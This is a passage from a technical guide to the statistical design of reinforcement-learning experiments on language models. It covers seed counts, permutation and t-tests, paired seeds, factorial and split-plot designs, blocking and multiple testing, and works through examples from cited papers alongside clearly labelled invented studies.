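A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor has no effect. A t-test calculates it by assuming that results follow a bell curve, which three runs are too few to check. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the condition labels among the runs.

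In the formatting study at β = 0, the three runs with the bonus had drifts of 9, 13 and 14, and the three without it had drifts of 4, 4 and 7. There are 20 ways to label three of the six runs as having the bonus, and if the bonus had no effect, each would be equally likely. Only the actual labeling and its reverse give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

With three runs per arm, a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, however far apart the arms are, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Four runs per arm give 70 divisions and a minimum p-value of 0.029, and five give 252 and a minimum of 0.008. A team that wants to test at the 5% level therefore needs at least four runs per arm, and with exactly four, every run in one arm has to have a higher value than every run in the other.

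The t-test gives a stronger result for the same six drifts, p = 0.02, because it assumes that drifts follow a bell curve. That assumption may be reasonable if many earlier runs of similar recipes looked bell-shaped, but without it, three runs against three cannot establish significance.

### Using the same seeds in both arms

Many teams train both arms with the same seeds and compare the runs pair by pair, hoping that a lucky seed will help both arms equally and cancel out in the difference. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired runs this way in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*. They compared their method, VEP-RL, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. The seed controlled the data order and the sampling of answers. The table shows the average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

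| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

*FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the relevant formula. With M pairs, the average gain has a variance of

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × covariance)/M

where the covariance is positive if runs with the same seed tend to do well or badly together. With independent seeds, the last term vanishes. Independent arms with the standard deviations above would give gains with a standard deviation of √(0.32² + 0.34²), or about 0.47. The actual figure was 0.61, so pairing bought nothing here. The correlation between the arms was about −0.7, but with only three pairs, chance produces a correlation at least that strong about half the time. The data therefore don't show that sharing seeds was harmful either.

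Pairing also always leaves fewer numbers from which to estimate the noise. Three pairs provide three, while two separate arms of three runs provide six. The paired 95% interval therefore extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the average, instead of 2.78. Xiao and colleagues report an interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points for the gain, and an unpaired analysis of the same runs would give about 2.4 to 3.9. Both intervals are well above zero. A team should still choose between the two analyses before training, because picking the narrower interval afterwards would make the results look more certain than they are.

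The repeated seeds are evidence that DAPO and VEP-RL perform differently, but they don't isolate the cause, because the two recipes differ in their clipping limits, KL penalty and handling of overlong answers as well as in how they weight updates. Ordinary GRPO is a closer control, since VEP-RL changes only the weighting of its updates. GRPO scored 84.19 but was not included in the repeated seeds. The 3.7-point gap between GRPO and VEP-RL is probably real because it is much larger than the seed noise, provided that GRPO is about as stable across seeds as the other two.

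If both arms have the same σ and the correlation between them is ρ, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by roughly 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. In a small study, however, the correlation must first offset the wider interval. Pairing helps only if the correlation exceeds about 0.6 with three pairs, 0.3 with five pairs or 0.15 with ten pairs.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studied a simulated economy and attributed such correlations to shared starting conditions, shared random events and overlapping learning trajectories. In RL on a language model, two arms can share the data order and the starting values of any LoRA matrices. They can't share sampled answers for long, because their weights soon differ. Shared seeds are therefore most likely to help in short runs, in arms with nearly identical recipes, and in setups where the starting values or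 the data order cause much of the variation.

Even then, setting the same seed in both arms may not give them the same data. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two networks of different sizes in a program with a single random-number generator. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so all later draws differ between the arms. Something similar could happen in a language-model study if one arm writes longer answers and the generator used to sample them also shuffles the prompts. Patterson and colleagues recommend a separate generator for each source of randomness.

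Paired runs use a different permutation test, which Mao and colleagues used in comparisons with up to 32 seeds. If the recipes are equivalent, each pair's difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the test tries every combination of signs. Three pairs allow eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. Xiao and colleagues' three gains would get that value, compared with 0.012 from their paired t-test. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

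### When some runs fail outright

The calculations so far assume that results scatter evenly around an average. Sometimes they form two clusters instead, because most runs succeed and a few fail. The Greek model may be an example, since one of its three runs was poor. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three might end up about 8 points low.

If that is right, the recipe hardly ever produces a model near the 73.8% average. Comparisons between averages also become unreliable. Suppose a team trains three runs in each of two identical arms, and each run has a one-in-three chance of failing. The arms will have different numbers of failures about two-thirds of the time, and each extra failure lowers an arm's average by about 2.5 points. The team could easily report the resulting difference as an effect of the recipe.

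A small study may also miss the failures entirely. If a third of runs fail, the chance that n runs include at least one failure is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 70% for three runs and 87% for five. It takes eight runs to reach 95%. Rarer failures take far more runs to catch. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard RL algorithm, on a simple navigation task where about 5% of runs went badly wrong. About 60% of the time, a sample of ten runs contained no failures, which made the algorithm look better and more consistent than it was. They found that about 20 runs were enough to show the variation. That seems optimistic, because at a 5% failure rate, 36% of samples of 20 would still contain no failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take 59 runs.

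The interquartile mean reduces the influence of extreme runs by leaving out the top and bottom quarters before averaging. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide an algorithm's failures, and consider it more useful for combining scores from many tasks of very different difficulty. A study of causes should report every run and keep failed runs in the analysis, because the recipe may have influenced which runs failed. It should also treat the failure rate as an outcome, since a reward that makes training collapse more often has had an important effect. Detecting such an effect takes many runs, about 20 per arm to tell a failure rate of one in three from a rate of zero.

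### Which test to use

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that allows the two arms to have different amounts of noise. The main alternative is to bootstrap the runs and record how much the difference between the averages varies. They compared the two methods by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and testing for a difference. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false alarm. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%, while the rate for Welch's test was slightly above 5%.

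Patterson and colleagues prefer the bootstrap as a default because it makes fewer assumptions about how the results are distributed, but many of their examples have 30 runs or more. With three runs, the bootstrap can draw only ten different samples, none of which can contain a value outside the observed range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs and good from about ten. That finding applies to scores combined across many tasks, and the paper warns that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs. An internal measure is more like a single task, so Welch's test is the better choice for most studies of this kind.

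A common shortcut is to draw a 95% interval around each arm's average and check whether the intervals overlap. If they don't, the arms differ. But Patterson and colleagues point out that this check has low power. When the arms are equally noisy, the intervals separate only if the difference is at least about 1.4 times as large as a test on the difference itself would require.

Colas and colleagues also recommend using a significance level stricter than 5%, correcting for the number of comparisons, estimating σ from a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then training more seeds than the calculation gives. The stricter level reflects an example in their paper, where two sets of five seeds differed at p = 0.031 even though both ran the same code. A pilot of 20 runs is realistic for a small simulated robot, but for a large language model it would exceed the whole budget of most studies, so a team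 will usually have to combine the variances from several arms or use the safety factors above.

### Adding seeds in stages

A team that can't predict σ will get too many false alarms if it trains a few seeds, runs a test, and adds more seeds whenever the result isn't significant, because each new test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm about 14% of the time.

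Sequential tests solve this by using a stricter threshold at each stage. In AdaStop, the team chooses the number of runs per batch and the maximum number of batches in advance. After each batch, the program runs a permutation test on all the results so far, using thresholds that keep the total false-alarm rate within 5%. Training stops as soon as the difference is large enough.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on stored results from two robot-control algorithms. With up to five batches of four runs, it reached a power of 82% using about 12 runs per algorithm on average, while conventional tests needed 15 to reach 80%. This saving is useful but modest, and the team still needs enough compute for 20 runs per algorithm in case the early results are unclear. With up to two batches of five, the power was only 47%, and AdaStop used an average of nine of the ten possible runs. In some very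 small designs, the test could never find a difference because there were too few ways to shuffle the labels.

Mathieu and colleagues advise allowing for at least 30 runs per arm in total, which is too many for most work on large models. Their guarantee also applies to any kind of difference between two sets of results, not only a difference in averages. When they simulated two arms with equal averages, one of which had results in two clusters, the test reported a difference up to about 10% of the time. This rose to 20% when one run in ten did far better than the rest.

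A simpler approach is to estimate σ from the first batch and use it to choose the final number of runs. If the team looks only at the spread within each arm, and not at the difference between arms, it can include the first batch in the final analysis with very little increase in false alarms.

### From effect size to number of seeds

The team has to choose Δ before doing any of these calculations. In one example, Colas and colleagues set it to the difference they saw in a pilot with five runs per arm, which was 1,382 points of reward with a standard error of about 745. The true effect could easily have been half as large, and detecting it would then have taken four times as many runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using the smallest improvement that the team would care about. For an internal measure, this could be the smallest shift that visibly changes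 the model's answers when the team produces it by steering.

An alternative to training more seeds is to reduce σ. The number of runs depends on σ², so even a moderate reduction helps. Verma reports that storing weights in a four-bit format cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, and the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. But the number format is part of the recipe, so changing it might also change the effect being measured. Averaging out measurement error leaves the recipe unchanged. In the formatting study, if each run had its own dictionary, averaging over three dictionaries per run would reduce the total variance from about 4 to 2.5. The formula would then give 10 runs per arm instead of 16 to detect a difference of 2 in drift.

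The table below uses the t-test at the 5% level. The second and third columns give the effect as drift in the formatting study (σ = 2) and as accuracy in a stable RL setup (σ = 0.5 points). The last column gives the number of pairs needed if runs with the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. If σ comes from a small pilot, the team should first multiply it by the safety factor. For example, if a pilot of five runs gives σ = 2, the team should plan for σ = 3.2 and would need about 12 runs per arm, instead of 6, to detect a difference of 4. An interaction between two factors needs more runs than the table shows.

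| Effect | Drift, if σ = 2 | Accuracy in points, if σ = 0.5 | Runs per arm, 80% power | Runs per arm, 90% power | Pairs, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2σ | 4 | 1.0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 1.5σ | 3 | 0.75 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| 1σ | 2 | 0.5 | 17 | 23 | 10 |
| 0.75σ | 1.5 | 0.38 | 29 | 39 | 16 |
| 0.5σ | 1 | 0.25 | 64 | 86 | 34 |

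## Arranging the runs so that causes can be separated

Comparing two arms tests one suspected cause. Most RL studies have several, such as the reward, the KL penalty and the starting checkpoint, so the team has to choose which combinations to train. That choice affects how many runs the study needs and whether it can detect when the effect of one cause depends on another.

### One factor at a time, or all combinations

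A common approach is to train a baseline recipe, change one setting in each further arm, and compare that arm with the baseline. With three two-level factors, this takes four arms, while a full factorial design takes eight, one for each combination of settings.

The factorial design has more arms but needs fewer runs. Suppose a team spreads N runs evenly over the eight arms, and runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of σ. Half of all the runs use one reward and half use the other, so the main effect of the reward is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each. Its standard error is

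√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The same N runs also give the main effects of the penalty and the checkpoint, with the same standard error, because each factor splits the runs into two halves in a different way. Both levels of the other factors appear equally often in each half, so their average effects cancel when the halves are compared.

When a team varies one factor at a time, each effect rests on only two of the four arms. To reach a standard error of 2σ/√N, each arm needs N/2 runs, so the study needs 2N in total. For example, 16 runs in a factorial design are as precise as 32 runs that vary one factor at a time. (Giving the baseline more runs than the other arms reduces the total slightly, to about 1.9N.)

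The saving grows with the number of factors. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 participants to test seven components of a treatment for depression. Seven separate trials of the same precision would have needed about 4,400 in total.

Varying one factor at a time estimates each factor's effect with the others at their baseline settings, while a main effect in a factorial design is the factor's average effect across the settings of the others. The two are equal if the factors don't interact, but a team that never changes two factors together can't check whether they do.

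*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports a result that probably depends on the baseline. Changing the rewards for wrong and right answers from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0, with everything else held fixed, stopped the models from learning the best policy. Under GRPO this change would make no difference, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. The harm therefore seems to come from combining negative rewards with an update rule that doesn't subtract the average.

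Changing one factor at a time can still be a good way to improve a recipe, if the team keeps each change that helps before trying the next. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* compared this strategy with balanced designs, using data from 27 full factorial experiments. The relative gains depended on how noisy the results were and how strongly the factors interacted. But that comparison was about finding better settings, which doesn't require accurately estimating each factor's contribution.

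### A worked example with two causes

In this invented study, a team measures how far RL shifts a model's activations along some direction. The team trains with either a random or a correctness reward, and with the KL penalty either on or off. Each of the four arms has four seeds, and σ is 1.5. The table gives the average shift in each arm.

| Reward | Penalty on | Penalty off | Effect of removing the penalty |
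|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Effect of the correctness reward | 1.0 | 4.0 | |

The main effect of the correctness reward is the average of 1.0 and 4.0, which is 2.5. The main effect of removing the penalty is also 2.5. Each has a standard error of 2 × 1.5/√16, or 0.75. Estimating σ from 16 runs with four group averages leaves 12 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for each main effect runs from about 0.9 to 4.1, which excludes zero, so both factors matter on average.

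The interaction is the difference between the two differences, 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. Its standard error is 1.5, so it is 2.0 standard errors from zero, below the 2.18 required for significance at the 5% level with 12 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 6.3. The data suggest, but don't establish, that the penalty weakens the effect of the reward.

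The team could easily overstate this result by testing the reward separately at each setting of the penalty. The reward's effect is 4.0 without the penalty (interval 1.7 to 6.3) and 1.0 with it (interval −1.3 to 3.3). Only the first effect is significant, but concluding that the reward works only without the penalty would require evidence that the two effects differ, and the test of that difference has a p-value of 0.07.

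Varying one factor at a time would have been misleading here. A team starting from the random reward with the penalty on would find that switching to the correctness reward adds 1.0 and that removing the penalty also adds 1.0, so they would predict a shift of 3.0 with both changes. The actual shift is 6.0. A team starting from the correctness reward without the penalty would find that reversing either choice removes 4.0. Those two effects add up to 8.0, but reversing both choices removes only 5.0. The 5.0 therefore can't be divided uniquely between the reward and the penalty.

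An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. The correctness reward adds 1.0 to the shift when the penalty is on and 4.0 when the penalty is off. The disagreement looks much smaller in ratios, because the reward doubles the shift with the penalty on and triples it with the penalty off. The team should choose the scale before it sees the results.

### Why interactions need more runs

Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why estimates of interactions are less precise than estimates of main effects. With N runs split equally among four arms, each arm's average has a variance of σ²/(N/4). The interaction combines all four averages, so its variance is 16σ²/N and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of a main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so estimating an interaction as precisely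 as a main effect takes four times as many runs.

Estimating an interaction takes 16 times as many runs as estimating a main effect if the interaction is half as large, which Gelman considers a reasonable default assumption. It takes 4 times as many if the two are equally large, and the same number if the interaction is twice as large.

A study with 80% power for a main effect has about 10% power for an interaction half as large. If such an interaction reaches significance, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true value. In the invented study, four seeds per arm give about 45% power to detect an interaction of 3.0, and 80% power would take about nine. A team with fewer runs should report the interval for the interaction and should not conclude from a non-significant result that the effects of the two causes add up.

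RL sometimes produces interactions as large as the main effects. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues trained small language models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When the base model rarely tried switching, a run usually learned to switch for all nine test rules or for none. The chance of learning depended on the expected number of GRPO groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. With the team's usual recipe, a run had even odds of learning when that number was about 35.

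Adding a KL penalty alone raised the number of groups needed by a factor of about 1.5. So did dividing by the group's standard deviation, a standard GRPO step that the team's usual recipe leaves out. Using both required about as many groups as using neither, whereas independent effects would have raised the number by a factor of about 2.3. The penalty's coefficient was 1, far above the common 0.04, so the interaction may be smaller in ordinary recipes.

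All-or-nothing learning can also create misleading interactions. Suppose a penalty raises the number of successful groups needed from 35 to about 50. With or without the penalty, almost every run fails in arms where the expected number of such groups is only five, and almost every run succeeds where it is 500. The penalty would seem to matter only in arms between these extremes, although it raises the threshold by the same factor in every arm. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the threshold itself.

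### What an incomplete set of arms can separate

Published ablations often cover only some of the combinations. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated data with a known cause to work out why an advertising campaign's results had changed. An answer counts as correct if it names the right cause and, where necessary, the exact part of the traffic affected.

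The ablation varied three factors. The reward gave either partial credit alone or partial credit plus a term for fully correct answers. RL started either from the original model or from a checkpoint with supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 examples. The penalty's coefficient was either 0 or 0.005. The team trained four of the eight combinations, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for each.

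| Starting checkpoint | Reward | β = 0 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | Partial credit only | 59.6 | Not trained |
| After supervised fine-tuning | With added term | 75.7 | 72.4 |
| Original model | Partial credit only | Not trained | Not trained |
| Original model | With added term | 43.4 | Not trained |

These arms allow three comparisons, each changing one factor of the best recipe. The added reward term raises the result by 16.1 points, supervised fine-tuning raises it by 32.3, and the penalty lowers it by 3.3. Each figure holds only when the other two factors are set as in the best recipe.

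The missing arms could well have given different results. Under partial credit, RL lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 63.7% to 59.6%. A penalty that holds the model near its starting point might have limited that drop, even though it seemed slightly harmful with the better reward. Training the fine-tuned checkpoint with partial credit and the penalty would test this. Another arm, starting from the original model with partial credit and no penalty, would show whether the added reward term also helps without supervised fine-tuning.

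The scores before RL complete one two-by-two comparison, with and without fine-tuning and with and without RL. RL with the added term raised the original model from 15.9% to 43.4%, a gain of 27.5 points, and the fine-tuned model from 63.7% to 75.7%, a gain of 12.0. Sun and colleagues describe RL as additive to supervised fine-tuning, and it did give a further gain. But the effects were not additive in the statistical sense, because the gain from RL was less than half as large after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that both kinds of training teach the model to give its answer in a usable form. The share of the original model's answers that could be scored was 53% before RL and 68% afterwards, while all of the fine-tuned model's answers could be scored before RL.

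The paper reports no repeated seeds. The 16- and 32-point effects are probably real, because most of the repeated-seed RL studies described earlier found standard deviations of about a point or less. The 3.3-point effect of the penalty is much less certain.

### A historical case: PPO and TRPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows how running the missing combinations of changes can change an explanation. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits the KL distance between the policies before and after each update. PPO replaced this limit with clipping, and researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better results. But the standard PPO program also contained nine details that the TRPO program lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training.

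They trained each update rule with and without such details on three simulated robots, with at least 80 runs per estimate. The last two rows of the table give the main effects.

| Update rule | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
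| Effect of PPO's rule | | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Effect of the details | | 408 | 397 | 288 |

The usual comparison was between PPO with the implementation details and TRPO without them, which scored 501 points lower on Walker2d. The details account for much of this gap, but their exact share depends on whether they are added before or after the switch from TRPO to PPO. Adding them to TRPO gains 259 points, while adding them to PPO gains 557.

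On Humanoid, PPO's rule scored 88 points higher than TRPO's without the implementation details and 224 points lower with them. Uneven tuning may explain part of this reversal, because the team searched for the best set of details for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO.

The details also affected how PPO stayed near its previous policy. In well-tuned runs on Humanoid, the average KL distance between successive policies remained small with or without them. But the distance tended to rise during training without the details, while with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. In both cases, the largest probability ratios exceeded the clipping limit. A team that wants to credit an internal change to an RL algorithm therefore needs to keep such details the same in every arm or treat them as a factor.

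### Training only half of the combinations

Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors give 32. A fractional factorial design requires training runs for only a balanced subset of them. The smallest useful example, shown here with the factors from TRACE, has three factors and four arms.

| Reward | Starting checkpoint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| With added term | Fine-tuned | On |
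| With added term | Original | Off |
| Partial credit only | Fine-tuned | Off |
| Partial credit only | Original | On |

Each level appears in two arms, so all the runs contribute to the estimate of every main effect. With the same number of runs, each estimate has half the variance it would have with Sun and colleagues' four arms.

The disadvantage is that the penalty is used only in the arm with both the added reward term and fine-tuning, and in the arm with neither. Suppose the penalty does nothing, but the added term works better after fine-tuning. The two penalised arms will then have the higher average, and the penalty will appear to help. Statisticians call two effects aliased when the same comparison measures both. In this design, as NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* explains, each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two factors. Adding seeds gives a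 more precise estimate of the sum of the two aliased effects but does not separate them.

The design works if interactions between factors are small, an assumption called sparsity of effects. Results from TRACE and the puzzle models make this assumption risky for RL. With only four arms, changing one factor at a time is safer, because each estimate compares runs that differ only in that factor, with the others held at known settings.

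Aliases do less harm in larger designs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small language model during pretraining, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence about RL. The changes were an attention gate (G), an optimiser called Muon (M), extra normalisation (S), layers of specialised sub-networks called experts (E), and a hybrid that replaced most of the attention layers with another kind of memory (H). The study measured the model's prediction loss on new text, where lower is better.

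Sengupta trained models with the 16 combinations in which an odd number of the five changes were switched on, using two seeds for each. G is on whenever an even number of the other four are on, so its main effect is aliased with the four-way interaction of M, S, E and H. The interaction of G and M is aliased with the three-way interaction of S, E and H. The same pattern holds for the other changes, so main effects and two-way interactions are not aliased with one another.

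*Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a clinical trial with the same 16-of-32 design. The trial's planners accepted the aliasing because their theory predicted no sizeable three-way or four-way interactions. RL researchers rarely have a theory detailed enough to support that assumption.

Sengupta's repeated runs changed the conclusions. With one seed per combination, the study had 16 results to estimate 16 quantities: the overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions. This left no results to estimate the noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and infers the noise from the spread of the estimates, and got a σ of about 0.020. The repeated runs gave 0.0036, less than a fifth as much. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were real.

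In the first analysis, only the effects of E, M and H were distinguishable from zero. With the smaller σ, the effect of S and six of the two-way interactions were as well. E lowered the loss by 0.098 on average, M by 0.051, H by 0.037 and S by 0.019, while G had almost no average effect.

Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine. This is fair for the recipe as a whole, but the largest interaction, between Muon (M) and the hybrid (H), matters when deciding whether to use the hybrid. Sengupta reports an interaction as half the difference between one factor's effect with and without the other, and the value for M and H is 0.012. If the aliased three-way interaction is small, the hybrid therefore lowered the loss by about 0.049 without Muon and by about 0.024 with it.

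An extra run gives some reason to doubt that all interactions among three or more changes are small. Adding the gate alone to a model with none of the changes lowered the loss by 0.019, whereas the two-way interactions estimated for the same seed predict a change of less than 0.001. The gap is about four times what run-to-run noise would typically produce. Some interactions among three or more changes are therefore probably present, and they may have affected the two-way estimates. Training the other 16 combinations, or a few chosen ones, would help to separate the two kinds of interaction. The extra run also shows why testing a component on its own can mislead, since the gate's average benefit across the other combinations was close to zero.

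An RL study will probably give less clear results than Sengupta's from the same number of runs. Sengupta's largest effect was about 27σ. With 32 runs, a main effect has a standard error of about 0.35σ, so the study can reliably detect main effects of about 1σ and interactions of about 2σ.

### More than two levels of the penalty

Comparing two values of the KL penalty coefficient shows only how the effects of those two values differ, and studies use very different values. The coefficient was 0.001 in a mathematics experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), 0.005 in TRACE, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 1 in the puzzle study.

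The formula for the optimal policy suggests that the response will be nonlinear over this range. With a reward of 0 or 1, the factor exp(1/β), which multiplies the odds of a correct answer in the earlier formula, rises from 2.7 when β is 1 to about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 70 billion when β is 0.04. At the lower values, the penalty hardly restricts which policy training could reach, although it may still affect how the model gets there.

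*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) found this kind of flat region, where penalties with coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. (These coefficients aren't comparable with the ones above because the reward has a different scale.) In such a setting, a team that compared no penalty only with a weak one would conclude that regularisation doesn't matter, but testing a much stronger penalty could reverse that conclusion.

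Even a penalty with a moderate coefficient can be essential in another setting. In other *Target Policy Optimization* experiments, where the model received a sparse reward at the end of each attempt, removing a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 made GRPO collapse, and its error grew during training. These models had no pretrained reference, so the penalty was for moving away from the policy that generated the current batch. It was therefore a different factor from the usual penalty of the same name, which is measured from a pretrained reference.

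Testing for a bend requires at least three levels. The simplest measure is the distance between the middle arm's average and the midpoint of the two outer averages. With n runs per arm, its standard error is σ√(1.5/n). In the invented study, the correctness reward gave a shift of 6.0 without the penalty and 2.0 with it. Suppose the team trains four more runs at half the penalty and finds an average shift of 5.5. A straight line would give 4.0, so the bend is 1.5, but its standard error is about 0.9, so four seeds are not enough to establish it.

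When the plausible values of β span several orders of magnitude, it makes more sense to use levels that differ by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and to add an arm at zero. The team can save runs by testing the extra levels with only the reward it cares about most.

### Blocking

Runs often have to be done in batches, and conditions can change between batches. A software update or a different type of GPU might alter the results. If the team in the invented study trained one arm per week, it couldn't distinguish the effect of the arm from the effect of anything else that changed from week to week.

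Blocking solves this by including every arm in every batch. NIST's *Randomized block designs* illustrates it with a furnace that behaves slightly differently each time it runs. Engineers comparing four treatments on 12 silicon wafers put one wafer from each treatment into each of three furnace runs, rather than heating each wafer separately, so differences between runs affect all the treatments equally. NIST's general rule is to block the factors that can be blocked and randomize the rest.

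The 16 runs of the invented study fit into four weekly batches, each with one run from every arm. The team should assign the runs within a batch to machines at random, then subtract each batch's average before estimating the noise. Subtracting the averages reduces the degrees of freedom from 12 to 9 and raises the significance threshold from 2.18 to 2.26 standard errors. Grouping runs this way, known as blocking, is worthwhile if differences between batches account for more than about 7% of the variance. Blocking also helps with measurement, because analysing every model on each type of GPU would have prevented the error that Chen, Le and colleagues found in their DPO result.

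A seed can also serve as a block. Sengupta used identical batches of text for all combinations that shared a seed, so a lucky choice of text would help all of them. In RL, blocking by seed has the same limits as pairing two arms by seed.

If a design has eight combinations of three factors but the cluster can train only four runs at once, the team can train the four combinations from the fractional design above in one batch and the other four in the next. Any difference between the batches is then aliased only with the three-way interaction, so it does not bias the estimates of the main effects or two-way interactions.

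### When the base model is hard to change

A team can change the reward or penalty for every run, but producing a new base model takes far more compute, so the team will usually train several arms from each base model. This is called a split-plot design, after farm experiments in which researchers could change the irrigation only for a whole field but could use different fertilisers on plots within it. Jones and Nachtsheim explain in *Split-Plot Designs* (2009) that such an experiment has two levels of noise, one between fields and one between plots in the same field.

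Here the base models correspond to fields and the RL runs to plots. Suppose a team wants to compare two pretraining datasets. It has three separately pretrained base models for each dataset, and from every base model it trains four RL arms, one for each combination of two rewards and two penalties, for a total of 24 runs. Assume the standard deviation is 2 between base models trained on the same data and 1.5 between RL seeds. The table compares the correct standard errors with those from an analysis that treats all 24 runs as independent.

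| Effect | Correct standard error | If all 24 runs counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 1.74 | 1.02 |
| Reward | 0.61 | 1.02 |

The team estimates the effect of the dataset by comparing two groups of three base models, so the 95% interval has only four degrees of freedom and extends 4.8 on either side of the estimate. They estimate the effect of the reward by comparing runs from the same base model, so differences between base models cancel and the interval extends 1.3 on either side. (This assumes that the reward has the same effect on every base model trained on the same data. Otherwise, a claim about base models in general needs the larger error term discussed earlier.) The incorrect analysis makes the team too confident about the dataset's effect and not confident enough about the reward's.

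Jones and Nachtsheim give a real example of both errors. Engineers tested how well four coatings protected steel bars from corrosion at three furnace temperatures, heating four bars at a time. An analysis that treated all the bars as independent found a significant effect of temperature (p = 0.003) but not of coating (p = 0.386). The correct analysis gave p = 0.209 for temperature and p = 0.002 for coating. It also found a significant interaction between temperature and coating, which the first analysis had missed.

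Sharing base models between runs can save a lot of compute. At the earlier figures of 15,000 GPU-hours for a base model and 600 for an RL run, the 24 runs above take about 104,000 GPU-hours with six base models, compared with about 374,000 if each run had its own.

The design needs more than one base model at each level of the hard-to-change factor. In TRACE, all the arms with supervised fine-tuning started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so adding RL seeds wouldn't show whether a second run of supervised fine-tuning would produce an equally good starting point. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did better in their main experiments, using ten base models per arm, each pretrained on its own set of games. But they trained only one RL run from each base model in an arm, so their results can't separate variation between base models from variation between RL runs.

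## Testing thousands of features with a handful of runs

Suppose a team trains three runs in each of two arms, fits a dictionary of 16,000 features at each of 30 layers, and tests every feature for a difference between the arms at the 5% significance level. If the factor under study has no effect, the tests will produce an average of 800 false positives per layer (16,000 × 0.05), or 24,000 across all 30 layers.

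A real study's number could be far from the average of 800, because all the tests use the same six runs and features that respond to similar text tend to change together. If one run drifts unusually far, thousands of features may change with it.

### Fixing one measure in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose one measure before training, such as the average drift of 20 paragraph-break features at one layer. The team then runs one test, and the earlier calculations of how many seeds it needs still apply. This assumes the team knows where to look and can define the measure without seeing the results.

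Researchers can use pilot runs to choose the candidate. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) compared ways of training dictionaries, treating each training run as one data point. They preregistered their metrics and main comparisons, chose one coefficient using pilot runs, and then trained 13 new seeds per arm for the tests. They labelled any later comparisons as exploratory.

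A team with a few measures can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of measures. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, whether or not the measures are correlated. With five measures, each test uses a level of 1%. With 16,000, the level falls to about 0.0003%, and a t-test on three runs per arm reaches it only if the difference between arms is at least about 37 standard errors.

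### Controlling the false discovery rate

A team that only wants a list of features to follow up can tolerate a few false positives. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among a study's significant results. If there are no significant results, the share counts as zero.

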